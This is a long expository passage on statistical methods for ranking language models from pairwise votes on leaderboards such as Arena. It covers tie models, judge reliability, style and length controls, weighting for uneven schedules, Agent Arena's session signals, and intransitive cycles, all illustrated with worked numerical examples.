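Ties are common on Arena. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 20.4% of 1.37 million votes on 129 models were ties. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports tie rates of 30% to 40% in three smaller sets of Arena votes, covering text, search and images.

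Two older models treat a tie as a third outcome. Write a and b for the positive strengths of A and B, and t for a number that sets how common ties are. Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that a voter declares a tie whenever the difference between the two answers is too small to notice, which gives

P(A wins) = a / (a + t·b) and P(B wins) = b / (b + t·a)

with a tie taking up the remaining probability. Davidson (1970) instead kept the ratio of wins to losses at a to b, however many ties there are:

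P(A wins) = a / (a + b + t·√(ab)) and P(tie) = t·√(ab) / (a + b + t·√(ab))

If t is set so that equally strong models tie 20% of the time, the two models give these chances of a win, tie and loss for A:

| Strength of A to B | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 40.0%, 20.0%, 40.0% | 40.0%, 20.0%, 40.0% |
| 2 to 1 | 57.1%, 17.9%, 25.0% | 54.0%, 19.1%, 27.0% |
| 8 to 1 | 84.2%, 8.1%, 7.7% | 76.8%, 13.6%, 9.6% |

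Both formulas predict fewer ties as the gap between two models grows. Tang and colleagues found almost no sign of this in 106,000 text votes. The chance of a tie stayed about the same until the most lopsided tenth of contests, where it was only 4% to 11% lower.

Ties seemed to depend more on the request. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 requests for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest requests and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. A tie may therefore mean that the request was too easy to separate the two models, so counting it as evidence that they are equally good would be a mistake.

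To test this, Tang and colleagues went through the votes in order, predicted each one from the ratings so far, and then updated the ratings. Skipping the updates for ties raised the accuracy of a running version of Bradley-Terry by about 1% in relative terms. On search votes, for example, it rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Dropping the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the gain did not come from using less data. The gain is small and may not carry over to Arena's method, which fits all votes at once.

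Ameli and colleagues included ties in the fit and let their frequency vary between pairings. A separate tie parameter for each of the 3,455 pairings in their data would have added too many parameters to the fit. They instead fitted a short list of numbers for each AI model and combined the two models' lists, using fixed weights, to get the tie parameter for each pairing.

They measured the error in the number of ties predicted for each pairing, with busy pairings counting for more. They did this for the votes used in the fit and, in a separate run, for a tenth of the votes that they had held out. (The two error columns can't be compared with each other, because the held-out set is much smaller.)

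| Tie model | Numbers fitted | Error on fitted votes | Error on held-out votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper, original | 130 | 103.5 | 67.4 |
| Rao-Kupper, 10 tie numbers per AI model | 1,419 | 23.1 | 32.1 |
| Rao-Kupper, 20 tie numbers per AI model | 2,709 | 16.8 | 66.4 |
| Davidson, original | 130 | 109.8 | 70.0 |
| Davidson, 10 tie numbers per AI model | 1,419 | 25.7 | 31.4 |
| Davidson, 20 tie numbers per AI model | 2,709 | 17.2 | 73.4 |

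Using ten numbers per model cut the held-out error by a little more than half. Twenty numbers fit the known votes better but predicted new votes no better than the originals, which suggests the extra numbers were fitting noise. Ameli and colleagues describe the improvement in fitting ties as two orders of magnitude, but pairing by pairing, it was about sixfold on the fitted votes and twofold on the held-out ones.

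Better tie models hardly change the ranking. Ameli and colleagues ranked AI systems with 30 versions of the fit, and any two versions put at least 98% of the pairs of systems in the same order. The differences were mostly among weaker systems.

The same study relaxed Thurstone's assumption that impressions of every competitor vary by the same amount, letting the spread differ between pairings. This changed the rankings more than the tie terms did. It cut the error in predicted wins from 29.7 to 17.4 on the votes used to fit the model, but only from 27.4 to 27.1 on held-out votes. There is therefore little evidence that the new order is more accurate.

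### Judges of unequal reliability

Many developers use AI models as judges because human votes are slow and expensive to collect. These judges differ in how well they can tell a better answer from a worse one. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, give each judge k a reliability rk:

log-odds that judge k prefers A to B = rk × (uA − uB)

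If A's strength exceeds B's by 0.69, a judge with a reliability of 1 prefers A at odds of 2 to 1. With a reliability of 2, the odds are 4 to 1, and with a reliability near zero, the vote is close to a coin toss. Doubling every reliability and halving every strength would leave all predictions unchanged, so Xu and colleagues fix the scale by requiring the reliabilities to multiply to 1.

The method needs no answer key. It gives a judge a high reliability if the judge's votes agree with the strengths that best explain all the judges' votes. This works well when judges make unrelated mistakes. If most of them share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, the fit will treat that bias as quality and rate the judges who share it as reliable.

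Xu and colleagues tested the method on simulated votes, where they knew the true strengths. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals from the ordinary fit contained it less often, and even less often as votes accumulated, because they narrowed around the wrong strengths.

They also had ten AI judges compare 20 models from an early set of Arena contests. The judge-aware ranking was closer than the ordinary fit to a Bradley-Terry ranking from human votes, scoring 0.9955 compared with 0.9699 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Three swaps of neighbouring models would produce a score of 0.9955. GPT-4 moved from third place to first, but its lead over Claude-v1 was only 0.003, and each model's interval extended about 0.21 in both directions.

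In a larger test with 45 models and 18 AI judges, the judge-aware fit's intervals averaged 0.185 wide, against 0.211 for the ordinary fit. The two fits use different scales, so this comparison overstates the method's advantage. In the Arena test, strengths ran from −0.58 to 0.73 in the judge-aware fit and from −0.82 to 1.11 in the ordinary one. The judge-aware intervals were slightly narrower there too, but they covered about a fifth of the range between the weakest and strongest models, compared with about a seventh for the ordinary intervals.

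A single reliability parameter also can't describe a judge that favours particular models. In September 2026 Arena reported that AI judges choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose those answers. A Bradley-Terry model could correct for this with an ordinary covariate that equals 1 when the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise.

Arena handles unreliable human voters more simply. Since September 2025 it has removed the votes of users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, instead of estimating how reliable each user is.

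### What a corrected score measures

The main objection to style control is that style may be part of what people want. Headings and a fuller reply may help someone who asks for an explanation, and in that case a fit that removes their effect also removes some of the quality. Arena accepted this point when it launched its factual ranking, writing that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do". It was more worried that style could hide errors, so it decided to look for the errors directly.

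Supporters can reply that the two scores measure different things. An ordinary score estimates which model people prefer when each model answers in its usual style, while a style-controlled score estimates which they would prefer if both answers had the same length and layout. Someone choosing a chatbot for everyday use may want the first, and a company that will reformat the output may want the second, so a leaderboard can offer both.

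The objection is also weaker for some covariates than for others. Nobody benefits from an answer being on the left, so correcting for position removes nothing that users value. The case for the developer term is less clear, because voters may like an answer that continues the tone of the chat, and people who stay with one company's models would get that benefit in practice.

Length is even harder to correct for. LMSYS notes that a model that explains its reasoning step by step may write longer answers and also get more of them right. The length coefficient would then include some of the benefit of the reasoning. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials of the effects of length and formatting, which would be the most direct way to separate the effect of length from that of reasoning.

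### When a covariate hardly varies

A covariate also causes trouble if it is nearly the same in all of a model's answers. Suppose A always writes long answers and B always writes short ones, and A wins 40 of their 60 contests. The votes fix only the sum of A's lead in strength and the effect of length, which must be ln 2, or 0.69. Each of these combinations fits the record equally well:

| Effect of length (v) | A's lead in strength | Lead in Elo points | Predicted chance that A wins |
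|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 120 | 66.7% |
| 0.41 | 0.29 | 50 | 66.7% |
| 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 66.7% |
| 1.10 | −0.41 | −70 | 66.7% |

More contests between A and B would not help, because their answers would always differ in length. Instead, v has to be estimated from contests that involve other models. Suppose a model E, whose answers vary in length, wins 50 of 100 contests against B when it writes briefly and 60 of 100 when it writes at length. E and B are then equally strong, v is 0.41, and A's lead over B shrinks from 120 points to 50.

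The correction also makes the result less certain. The 95% interval for A's lead was about 120 points plus or minus 93 before the correction, so A was clearly ahead. Afterwards it is 50 plus or minus 135, because the error in v adds to the error in A's own record. The correction also assumes voters value A's extra length exactly as much as they value E's. If A's answers are long because they are thorough and E's because they are padded, the correction subtracts too much from A's lead.

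On Scale AI's SEAL Showdown leaderboard, voters tended to favour answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that they take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a fit that includes terms for loading time, answer length, formatting, position and whether the user was already chatting with the model.

Controlling for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh with extended thinking, and from second to fourth without it. Models that think for longer are generally slower, so the fit must estimate the effect of waiting mainly from other differences in speed. If thinking makes answers both slower and better, the fit can attribute some of the improvement to loading time. Scale AI acknowledges that factors missing from its fit could explain the link between style and votes.

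Correcting for answer length is easier to justify than correcting for loading time, because most models vary the length of their answers from request to request, so a site with millions of votes can estimate v precisely. But a precise estimate does not show that v is the same for every model, and a site cannot use votes to check this for a model whose answers are always about the same length.

### Systems made of several parts

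The same formula can rank the parts of a system. An AI agent, for example, may combine a language model with a software framework and a set of tools. In an extension of Bradley-Terry, Arena gives each part its own strength and adds up the strengths on each side:

log-odds of A beating B = (sum of the strengths of A's parts) − (sum of the strengths of B's parts)

One project used this method to rank models, tools and frameworks together. Another, RedTeam Arena, ranked models, human players and the phrases players tried to make the models produce.

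This only works if the parts appear in different combinations. Suppose model A always runs on one framework and model B always runs on another, and A's system wins two contests in three. We can estimate from the votes that A's system is 120 points stronger, but not whether the model or the framework is responsible. Arena's fit can include a penalty on large strengths, which makes the answer unique. With a small penalty on the squares of the strengths, the fit would credit 60 points to the model and 60 to the framework. That even split comes entirely from the penalty, since any other split of the 120 points would fit the votes equally well.

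## The case for giving every pairing equal weight

Correcting for style or position doesn't change how often each pair of AI models meets. When some pairs meet far more often than others and additivity fails, the fitted ranking depends partly on which pairs meet most. Some researchers would solve this by having leaderboards schedule a balanced round robin, in which all pairs meet equally often, or weight their votes as if they had run one.

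### Counting wins

In a balanced round robin, a Bradley-Terry fit puts the models in the same order as their total wins. This follows from the condition that each model's actual wins must equal its expected wins. If every pair meets m times, the condition becomes

wins of i = m × (sum over all other models j of p(i,j))

If the fit makes A stronger than B, then A has a better predicted chance than B against every third model, and a better than even chance against B. So A has more expected wins than B. The fit matches each model's expected wins to its actual wins, so A must have more actual wins. By the same reasoning, two models with equal wins get equal strengths.

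The argument depends only on the shape of the formula, so the two orders match even when the votes don't follow the formula. The fit still adds a scale, such as Elo points, and a prediction for each pairing.

Ranking by total wins is called the Borda count, after Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century French mathematician who proposed a points system for elections. Each voter ranked the candidates, and a candidate earned points for every rival ranked lower, which amounts to counting wins in pairings. In a balanced round robin, a model's win rate gives its chance of beating an opponent picked at random from the rest of the field. That chance has a clear meaning even if a single strength score for each model can't describe how the models perform against each other.

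Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, defend win counting on three grounds, one of which is that it is several orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods. They call it Copeland counting, a name that more often refers to counting the opponents a competitor beats by a majority. The speed advantage matters less for leaderboards now that Bradley-Terry fits are also fast.

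Their other two arguments are stronger. Their guarantees for win counting hold for any table of win probabilities, including circular ones, whereas guarantees for the Bradley-Terry fit usually assume that the formula is true. Win counting also identifies the best k competitors using a number of contests within a constant factor of the fewest any method would need.

For these guarantees, Shah and Wainwright assume that every pair is equally likely to meet, and they define the best competitors as those most likely to beat a randomly chosen opponent. Win counting doesn't correct for a lopsided schedule, which is why B came out ahead of A in the first worked example.

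*On Top-k Selection from m-wise Partial Rankings via Borda Counting* (2022) extends the analysis to contests with more than two entrants. Counting finds the right top k as the data grow if the gap in average score between the competitors in places k and k+1 is above a certain threshold. If the gap is below a second threshold, the chance of error does not shrink to zero. In simulations, counting compared well with a method that estimates competitors' strengths, especially when the data did not follow the formula that method assumed.

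Win counting can also put a model first that loses to the runner-up. Take three new models, F, G and H, that meet 100 times per pairing:

| Pairing | Result |
|---|---|
| F against G | F wins 55, G wins 45 |
| F against H | F wins 60, H wins 40 |
| G against H | G wins 90, H wins 10 |

F beat both of the others, but G has the most wins, with 135 to F's 115 and H's 50, because it beat H, the weakest model, by a wide margin. The Bradley-Terry fit gives the same order and puts G 51 Elo points above F. It therefore predicts that G would win 57% of its contests against F, but G won 45%.

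Supporters of equal weights can reply that the score measures how well a model does against the whole field, and that anyone choosing between F and G can look at their direct record. That is fair, but most leaderboard readers see only the score.

### When the schedule picks the winner

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. With equal votes on each pairing, every model wins half its contests and all three tie. If the platform instead collects 400 votes on A against B and 100 on each of the other pairings, A has 240 + 40 = 280 wins, B has 160 + 60 = 220, and C has 40 + 60 = 100.

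The fit has to reproduce those totals with one strength per model. It puts A first, C second and B last, with 23 points between neighbours and about 47 between A and B. The totals come out right, but the individual pairings do not:

| Pairing | Votes | Actual win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 400 | 60% | 56.7% |
| B against C | 100 | 60% | 46.7% |
| C against A | 100 | 60% | 46.7% |

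The fit stays closest to the pairing with the most votes and predicts the wrong winner in the other two. The model that wins that pairing ranks first and the model that loses it ranks last, so the order would be B, A, C if B against C had the 400 votes, and C, B, A if C against A had them.

Collecting more votes in the same proportions doesn't help. With four million votes on A against B and a million on each of the other pairings, A would still lead B by 47 points, and the confidence interval around that lead would be very narrow.

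Circular results also raise the question of whether any single scale can describe the models, but a schedule can change the order even when results aren't circular. F beats G and H, and G beats H, so there is no circle here. With equal votes on each pairing, G leads F by 51 points. With the same win rates but 400 votes on F against G and 100 on each other pairing, F leads G by 8.

### Weighting votes as if the schedule had been balanced

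A platform that has already collected uneven votes can give each vote a weight. In its 2024 paper, LMSYS chose the strengths that minimise

sum over all votes of (1 / P(pair)) × (misfit to that vote)

where P(pair) is the chance that the platform drew that pair of models. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. In the circular example, the platform drew A against B two thirds of the time and each other pairing one sixth of the time. The weights are therefore 1.5 for each of the 400 votes and 6 for each of the others, so every pairing has a total weight of 600 and the three models tie.

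If every pair has met, the weighted fit ranks models by their average win rate across opponents, for the same reason that the ordinary fit ranks them by wins in a balanced round robin. The weights make the score an average over a fixed mix of pairings, which LMSYS set to uniform by default. They don't correct any error in the Bradley-Terry formula itself.

With weights, a platform can also sample unevenly on purpose, which LMSYS did to save votes. Its later rule for choosing pairs drew each one in proportion to how much one more vote would narrow the confidence interval for that pairing:

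chance of drawing a pair ∝ s/√n − s/√(n+1)

Here n is the number of votes the pair already has and s measures how much its results vary. If two pairs have the same s, one with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to come up as one with 400.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* entry for 23 July 2025 describes what Arena calls an improved scheme, which weights each pairing in inverse proportion to how often it appears. Arena wanted new and withdrawn models to count equally with the rest. LMArena later included this weighting in its public ranking code.

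The change widened Arena's confidence intervals and produced more ties, especially on leaderboards with few votes per model, such as the one for user-uploaded images. Arena had also just begun calculating its intervals with a direct formula instead of refitting the scores on many resampled copies of the votes. The two methods gave closely matching intervals, so the extra width came from the weights.

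The circular example shows roughly why weights have this effect. The 95% interval for the gap between A and B extends about 32 Elo points either way in the unweighted fit and about 39 in the weighted fit. It widens because, with weights, the 400 direct votes count for no more than 100 votes on another pairing, so the noise in those smaller samples has more influence. The interval for the gap between A and C hardly changes, from about 51 points either way to 52.

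Whether equal weighting is worthwhile depends on additivity. If additivity holds, weighted and unweighted fits approach the same strengths as votes accumulate, and the weights only add noise. If it fails, the weights reduce the schedule's influence on the ranking, which extra votes alone cannot do. With millions of votes, somewhat wider intervals seem acceptable for models that have met most of the field, but they are a bigger problem for a new model with a thousand votes.

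*Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena's policy on testing and listing models, states that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever sampling probabilities the company sets. That can be true only for pairings that have some chance of occurring, because the weight is 1/P, which is undefined when the pairing's probability P is zero. Models that were never on the site at the same time cannot meet, and neither can two unreleased models, because the policy requires at least one publicly available model in every contest.

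In the first worked example, A and C never met. Reweighting the two observed pairings, equally or otherwise, changes nothing, because the strengths already reproduce both results exactly. But if A and C had met and A had won only 70% of the time, a balanced round robin would have put A 59 points above B instead of 120.

Even with equal weights, the scores also depend on which systems are included. In the circular example, adding an exact copy of C would break the three-way tie and put B first, because B would then have two opponents that it usually beats.

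### Four ranking methods on two schedules

Balance should make the choice of ranking method less important, and there is some evidence that it does. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods on an uneven schedule and a nearly balanced one. The uneven data came from Arena and had 244,978 contests among 57 models, with 954 to 30,416 contests per model. The nearly balanced data came from SLAM, a tool for evaluating models on domain-specific questions, and had 2,858 contests among 11 models, with 501 to 529 per model.

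Two of the methods were Elo and Bradley-Terry. A third, Glicko, adds an uncertainty to each Elo rating, so that a rating based on few games moves faster and has less effect on opponents' ratings. In the Markov-chain method, a walker moves from model to model. At each step, the walker picks one of the current model's contests at random and goes to the winner with probability 0.8 and to the loser otherwise. A model's score is the share of time the walker spends on it.

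Daynauth and colleagues fitted each method to three quarters of the contests, then used it to predict how many times each model would beat each opponent in the remaining quarter. A perfect prediction has an accuracy score of 1, and a prediction of 60 wins scores 0.91 if the model won 50. They also counted how often the final ranking preserved the order of three models when the first usually beat the second and the second usually beat the third.

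| Method | Accuracy, uneven | Accuracy, balanced | Triples in order, uneven | Triples in order, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.90 | 0.87 | 68.2% | 52.5% |
| Glicko | 0.88 | 0.88 | 56.5% | 53.3% |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.82 | 0.87 | 77.3% | 56.7% |
| Markov chain | 0.77 | 0.88 | 51.4% | 51.7% |

On the balanced data, the four accuracy scores were almost identical. The Bradley-Terry ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with a ranking by plain win rate, which is what two swaps of neighbouring models would produce in a field of 11. In a perfectly balanced round robin, the two rankings would be the same. On the uneven data, accuracy ranged from 0.77 to 0.90, and the correlation between the Bradley-Terry and win-rate rankings was 0.91.

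The comparison does not isolate the effect of the schedule, because the Arena data also had five times as many models, 86 times as many contests, and different questions and judges. Balance didn't raise the share of triples that Bradley-Terry kept in order, perhaps because SLAM had only about 52 contests per pairing, so luck could decide which of two similarly strong models won the majority. The data support the claim that methods agree more on a balanced schedule, but not that they are more accurate.

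Daynauth and colleagues recommend Bradley-Terry for controlled evaluations and Glicko for large, uneven datasets. They advise against Elo, despite its high accuracy on the Arena data, because its results changed a lot with K and its rankings remained unstable even when averaged over more than 1,000 random orders of the games.

They think Bradley-Terry did poorly on the uneven data because it overestimates strong models with lopsided records. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. Bradley-Terry scored 0.82 for this model, and the other methods scored 0.92 or more. This explanation is doubtful. A Bradley-Terry fit reproduces each model's total wins, so it cannot predict too many wins overall for GPT-4 Turbo on the contests used in the fit. It could predict too many against some opponents and too few against others, which would mean that additivity failed.

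They also tried the weighted fit from the 2024 LMSYS paper, but it made a negligible difference to Bradley-Terry's weak performance on these data.

### The price of a full round robin

Doubling the number of models roughly quadruples the number of pairings a balanced schedule must cover. Daynauth and colleagues list this growth as a limitation of head-to-head evaluation, and Fang and colleagues note that comparing every pair becomes impractical when there are many models.

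Even if Arena had spread all its text votes evenly, each pairing would have only about 100. At the November 2026 voting rate, collecting 1,000 votes per pairing would take about 20 years.

The total is less daunting if the aim is only to rank models by average win rate. With 100 votes per pairing, each model would have 42,600 votes, enough to measure its average win rate to within half a percentage point. Drawing pairs at random with equal chances would do almost as well, and no pairing would need an exact number of votes. But every model would still have to remain available, and companies retire old models.

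Equal weighting also puts most of the weight on contests that few readers care about. The top 20 models form 190 pairings with one another, which is 0.2% of all pairings in the field, so the other 99.8% of the weight goes to pairings with at least one model from outside the top 20. If additivity holds, this only wastes votes, because results against weak models still help to place the strong ones. If it fails, a model could come first because it is unusually good at beating weak models, as G did against H. A leaderboard could give more weight to contests between leading models, but then someone has to choose how much.

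### Agent Arena and random assignment

Comparing each model with an average, instead of with each opponent, avoids the growth in pairings. In June 2026 Arena took this approach with Agent Arena, a leaderboard for AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line. In each session the site randomly picks one model to run the agent. The user works only with that agent and doesn't vote between two models.

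Arena scores each session on signals in its record. The June version had five:

- whether the user marked the task as a success;
- whether praise outnumbered complaints in the user's messages;
- whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it;
- how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command;
- whether it tried to use a tool that did not exist.

Because the draw is random, every model gets the same mix of users and tasks on average. A model has no opponents in a session, so there is no opponent mix to correct for. For each signal, Arena estimates how much better or worse the outcome is with model t than with a model drawn uniformly from the whole field:

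score of t = (sum of w × Y over t's sessions) / (sum of w over t's sessions) − (sum of w × Y over all sessions) / (sum of w over all sessions)

Y is the session's outcome on the signal, and the weight is

w = (1 / number of models) / (chance that the site drew the session's model)

Arena calls the result "net improvement" and averages it over the signals to get the headline score. It also gives recent sessions more weight, so the scores stay current as new models arrive and the mix of tasks changes.

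Suppose the site draws three models in 50%, 30% and 20% of sessions, and they succeed 70%, 60% and 50% of the time. The plain average over all sessions is 63%, which leans towards the model the site draws most often. Weighting the models' sessions by 0.67, 1.11 and 1.67 respectively counts each model equally and brings the average to 60%. Relative to that average, the models score +10, 0 and −10 points.

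In this example the weights shift every model's score by the same amount, so the gaps between models stay the same. The weights do affect the gaps when the chance of drawing a model changes over time. Without them, a model's average would then depend mostly on the weeks when the site drew it most often, and the tasks in those weeks might have been easier.

As of 13 August 2026, Agent Arena covered 49 models and 1,793,983 sessions (Arena, 2026). A round robin among these models would have 1,176 pairings, but this method needs only 49 averages, each based on about 36,600 sessions. If every session produced an outcome and all sessions counted equally, each success rate would be accurate to within about half a percentage point. The real intervals are wider because sessions are weighted unequally and many lack some of the signals.

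The method lacks the direct comparison that a vote provides. On Arena's text leaderboard, both models answer the same request, so a hard request affects both. In Agent Arena, one model may get a hard task and another an easy one, and these differences cancel out only over many sessions.

A score still depends on the field, since the baseline is the field's average. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort led the Arena launch table at +10.7% but had fallen to +7.73% by August. Stronger models had joined by then, including Claude Opus 5 at +12.19%, so GPT-5.5's score could have fallen even if it performed just as well. Scores from different months are therefore hard to compare, but the gaps between models on the same day don't depend on the baseline.

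Random assignment makes the comparison fair only if Arena scores the same kinds of sessions for every model. Two of the original signals did not meet this condition. The steerability signal measured only what happened after a user's correction, so a model that got things right the first time earned no credit. The command-line signal covered only sessions in which a command had failed. A model's own mistakes therefore determined which of its sessions counted, so those sessions were no longer a random sample.

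Since 30 September 2026, Arena's steerability signal has covered every turn that Arena can judge, and since 12 October its command-line signal has measured failures per command. Many models' scores shifted after the October change. On 18 November Arena published updated definitions for its signals and a new overall score, the Agent Arena Index.

The success signal, as Arena defined it in June, could have a milder form of the same problem. Pressing the approve or disapprove button is optional, and a model's behaviour may affect which users do it.

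## The case that no single strength describes the models

Fitting one strength, correcting it for style and giving every pairing equal weight all produce one number per AI model. Sceptics doubt that one number can describe how the models perform against each other. If they are right, more votes and a balanced schedule would make the scores more precise, but the scores would still predict the wrong winner in some pairings.

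### What additivity rules out

Under additivity, any two results among three models determine the third. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, show that strengths can reproduce a full table of win probabilities only if, for every three models,

log-odds of A beating B + log-odds of B beating C + log-odds of C beating A = 0

Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. Each of these win rates has log-odds of 0.405. Log-odds add in a Bradley-Terry model, so A must beat C with log-odds of 0.81, or 69.2% of the time. If A beats C at any other rate, no single strength per model can fit all three win rates.

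Additivity also implies the looser rule mentioned earlier, which statisticians call strong stochastic transitivity:

if P(A beats B) ≥ 1/2 and P(B beats C) ≥ 1/2, then P(A beats C) ≥ the larger of those two probabilities

Weak stochastic transitivity is even looser and requires only that A beats C at least half the time. In the 60% example, which rules hold depends on A's win rate against C.

| A's win rate against C | Strictest rule that holds | Consequence for a ranking |
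|---|---|---|
| 69.2% | Additivity | Strengths give the right order and the right win rates |
| Any other rate of 60% or more | Strong stochastic transitivity | The order is clear, but strengths give wrong win rates |
| 50% to 60% | Weak stochastic transitivity | A beats B, but B does better than A against C |
| Below 50% | None | The results form a cycle, and no order agrees with all three |

The earlier example of F, G and H belongs in the third row, because F beat G but did worse than G against H.

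Fang and colleagues note that every common formula based on the difference between two strengths obeys strong stochastic transitivity, including Thurstone's bell curve and the Rao-Kupper and Davidson formulas for ties. Switching to one of these formulas therefore does not help when the data violate that rule.

A Bradley-Terry fit can get the order wrong even when the players have a clear one. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang and colleagues construct five players ranked from 1 to 5. Player 2 beats player 3 60% of the time and player 5 99% of the time, but the record includes neither pairing. It includes player 2 beating player 4 70% of the time, player 4 beating player 5 51% of the time, and player 3 beating player 5 99% of the time. The fit therefore predicts that player 3 would beat player 2 98% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. More votes on the same pairings would not correct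 the error.

### Where cycles come from

Voters can produce a cycle even if each of them is consistent, which is known as the Condorcet paradox. Suppose a third of voters rank three models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) add in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* that one person who judges by several criteria can produce the same kind of cycle.

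Differences in skill can also cause a cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at three Go programs: Zen and two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo. One used a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other used a policy network, which suggests moves. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction | Extended Elo's prediction |
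|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

The extended version, multidimensional Elo, gives each competitor a strength u and two further numbers, c and d:

log-odds of A beating B = uA − uB + (cA × dB − dA × cB)

The term in brackets can favour A over B, B over C and C over A at once. If the three models have equal strengths and their extra numbers are (0.68, 0) for A, (−0.34, 0.59) for B and (−0.34, −0.59) for C, the term is about 0.4 in each of these pairings, which gives each model a 60% chance of beating the next.

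For eight Go programs, multidimensional Elo fit the observed win rates with an error of 0.35, compared with 0.85 for ordinary Elo. But it used three numbers per program, or 24 numbers for 28 pairings, so a close fit is unsurprising and is weak evidence of how well the method would predict new games.

### Separating strengths from cycles

Jiang and colleagues measure how much of a set of results strengths can explain. They treat the results as flows along the links of the comparison graph, for example by giving each link the log-odds for that pairing. They then look for the strengths that minimise

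sum over all pairings of (number of comparisons) × (observed log-odds − difference in strength)²

The part of the results that the strengths cannot explain is cyclic. For each model, the leftover flow in equals the leftover flow out, so no change to the strengths could account for it.

With three models and the same number of votes on each pairing, the cyclic part of each link is a third of the sum of the log-odds around the loop. In the cycle of 60% wins, the sum is 1.22, so each link's cyclic part is 0.41, which is all of its log-odds. The fitted strengths are therefore equal and predict a 50% win rate for every pairing.

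The results of F, G and H combine a part that a single strength per model can explain with a cyclic part that it can't. In Elo points, the differences around the loop add up to 34.9 + 381.7 − 70.4 = 346.2. Divided equally among the three links, that gives each a cyclic part of 115.4.

| Pairing | Result | Observed lead | Part due to strengths | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F over G | 55 to 45 | 34.9 | −80.5 | 115.4 |
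| G over H | 90 to 10 | 381.7 | 266.3 | 115.4 |
| F over H | 60 to 40 | 70.4 | 185.8 | −115.4 |

The cyclic part makes up 26% of the total sum of squares. The least-squares strengths put G about 80 points ahead of F, compared with 51 in the maximum likelihood fit, because least squares gives more weight to G's lopsided win over H.

Jiang and colleagues call the size of the cyclic part a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. A small cyclic part means the strengths account for most of the results, while Jiang and colleagues argue that a large one means no reasonable overall ranking exists.

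The location of the cycles affects which parts of the ranking are reliable. If most cycles lie within groups of three, the order of close neighbours is unreliable, but the order of distant models may be sound. For example, people's preferences may form a cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly everyone prefers the second group to the first. When some pairings are missing, a longer loop can also be inconsistent even though every triangle in the record adds up to zero. This cannot happen in a full round robin, so checking the triangles is enough there.

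Luck also produces cycles. Among three equally good models, the majorities form a cycle about a quarter of the time. Arena's 427 models form 12.9 million groups of three, so some cycles would appear in its votes even if additivity held exactly. An analyst therefore has to check whether the cyclic part is larger than luck alone would produce.

### Near-copies and divided voters

Under Luce's principle, a person's relative preference between two options does not depend on what other options are available. The standard objection is the red bus–blue bus problem. A traveller drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. The traveller would presumably still drive half the time and split the other trips between the two buses. Under Luce's principle, however, the car and the red bus must stay equally likely. The two buses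 are also equally likely, so the traveller would take each of the three options a third of the time.

This mistake does not arise on a leaderboard built from head-to-head votes, because each vote offers only two options. Adding a copy of a model leaves every other model's true strength unchanged if additivity holds, but it can reorder the other models if voters differ in ways that break additivity.

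Suppose 60% of voters rank three models J, K, L, 25% rank them K, J, L, and 15% dislike J's style and rank them K, L, J. J beats K 60% of the time and L 85% of the time, while K beats L every time. Each pair is compared 100 times, so the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the models by total wins.

| Model | Wins without a copy of L | Wins with a copy of L |
|---|---|---|
| J | 145 of 200 | 230 of 300 |
| K | 140 of 200 | 240 of 300 |
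| L | 15 of 200 | 65 of 300 |
| Copy of L | none | 65 of 300 |

Adding the copy moves K into first place, although voters' preferences haven't changed and J still beats K 60% of the time. This effect would remain even with unlimited votes. It is separate from the advantage a company can gain by entering several copies and hoping that one scores well by chance.

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, give an example in which copies of one system distort a prediction. A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With one copy of each system, a balanced Bradley-Terry fit predicts that A beats C 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, Lanctot and colleagues report that Elo predicts 63%. The many contests against B suggest that A and C are close, and they outweigh the direct contests between A and C.

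### Rankings from game theory

*Deviation Ratings* (2025) and *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) both present resistance to copies as a main attraction of game-theoretic ratings. *Deviation Ratings* argues that this resistance matters for language models because many prompts test overlapping skills. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* lists Balduzzi and colleagues' Nash averaging as a leading example.

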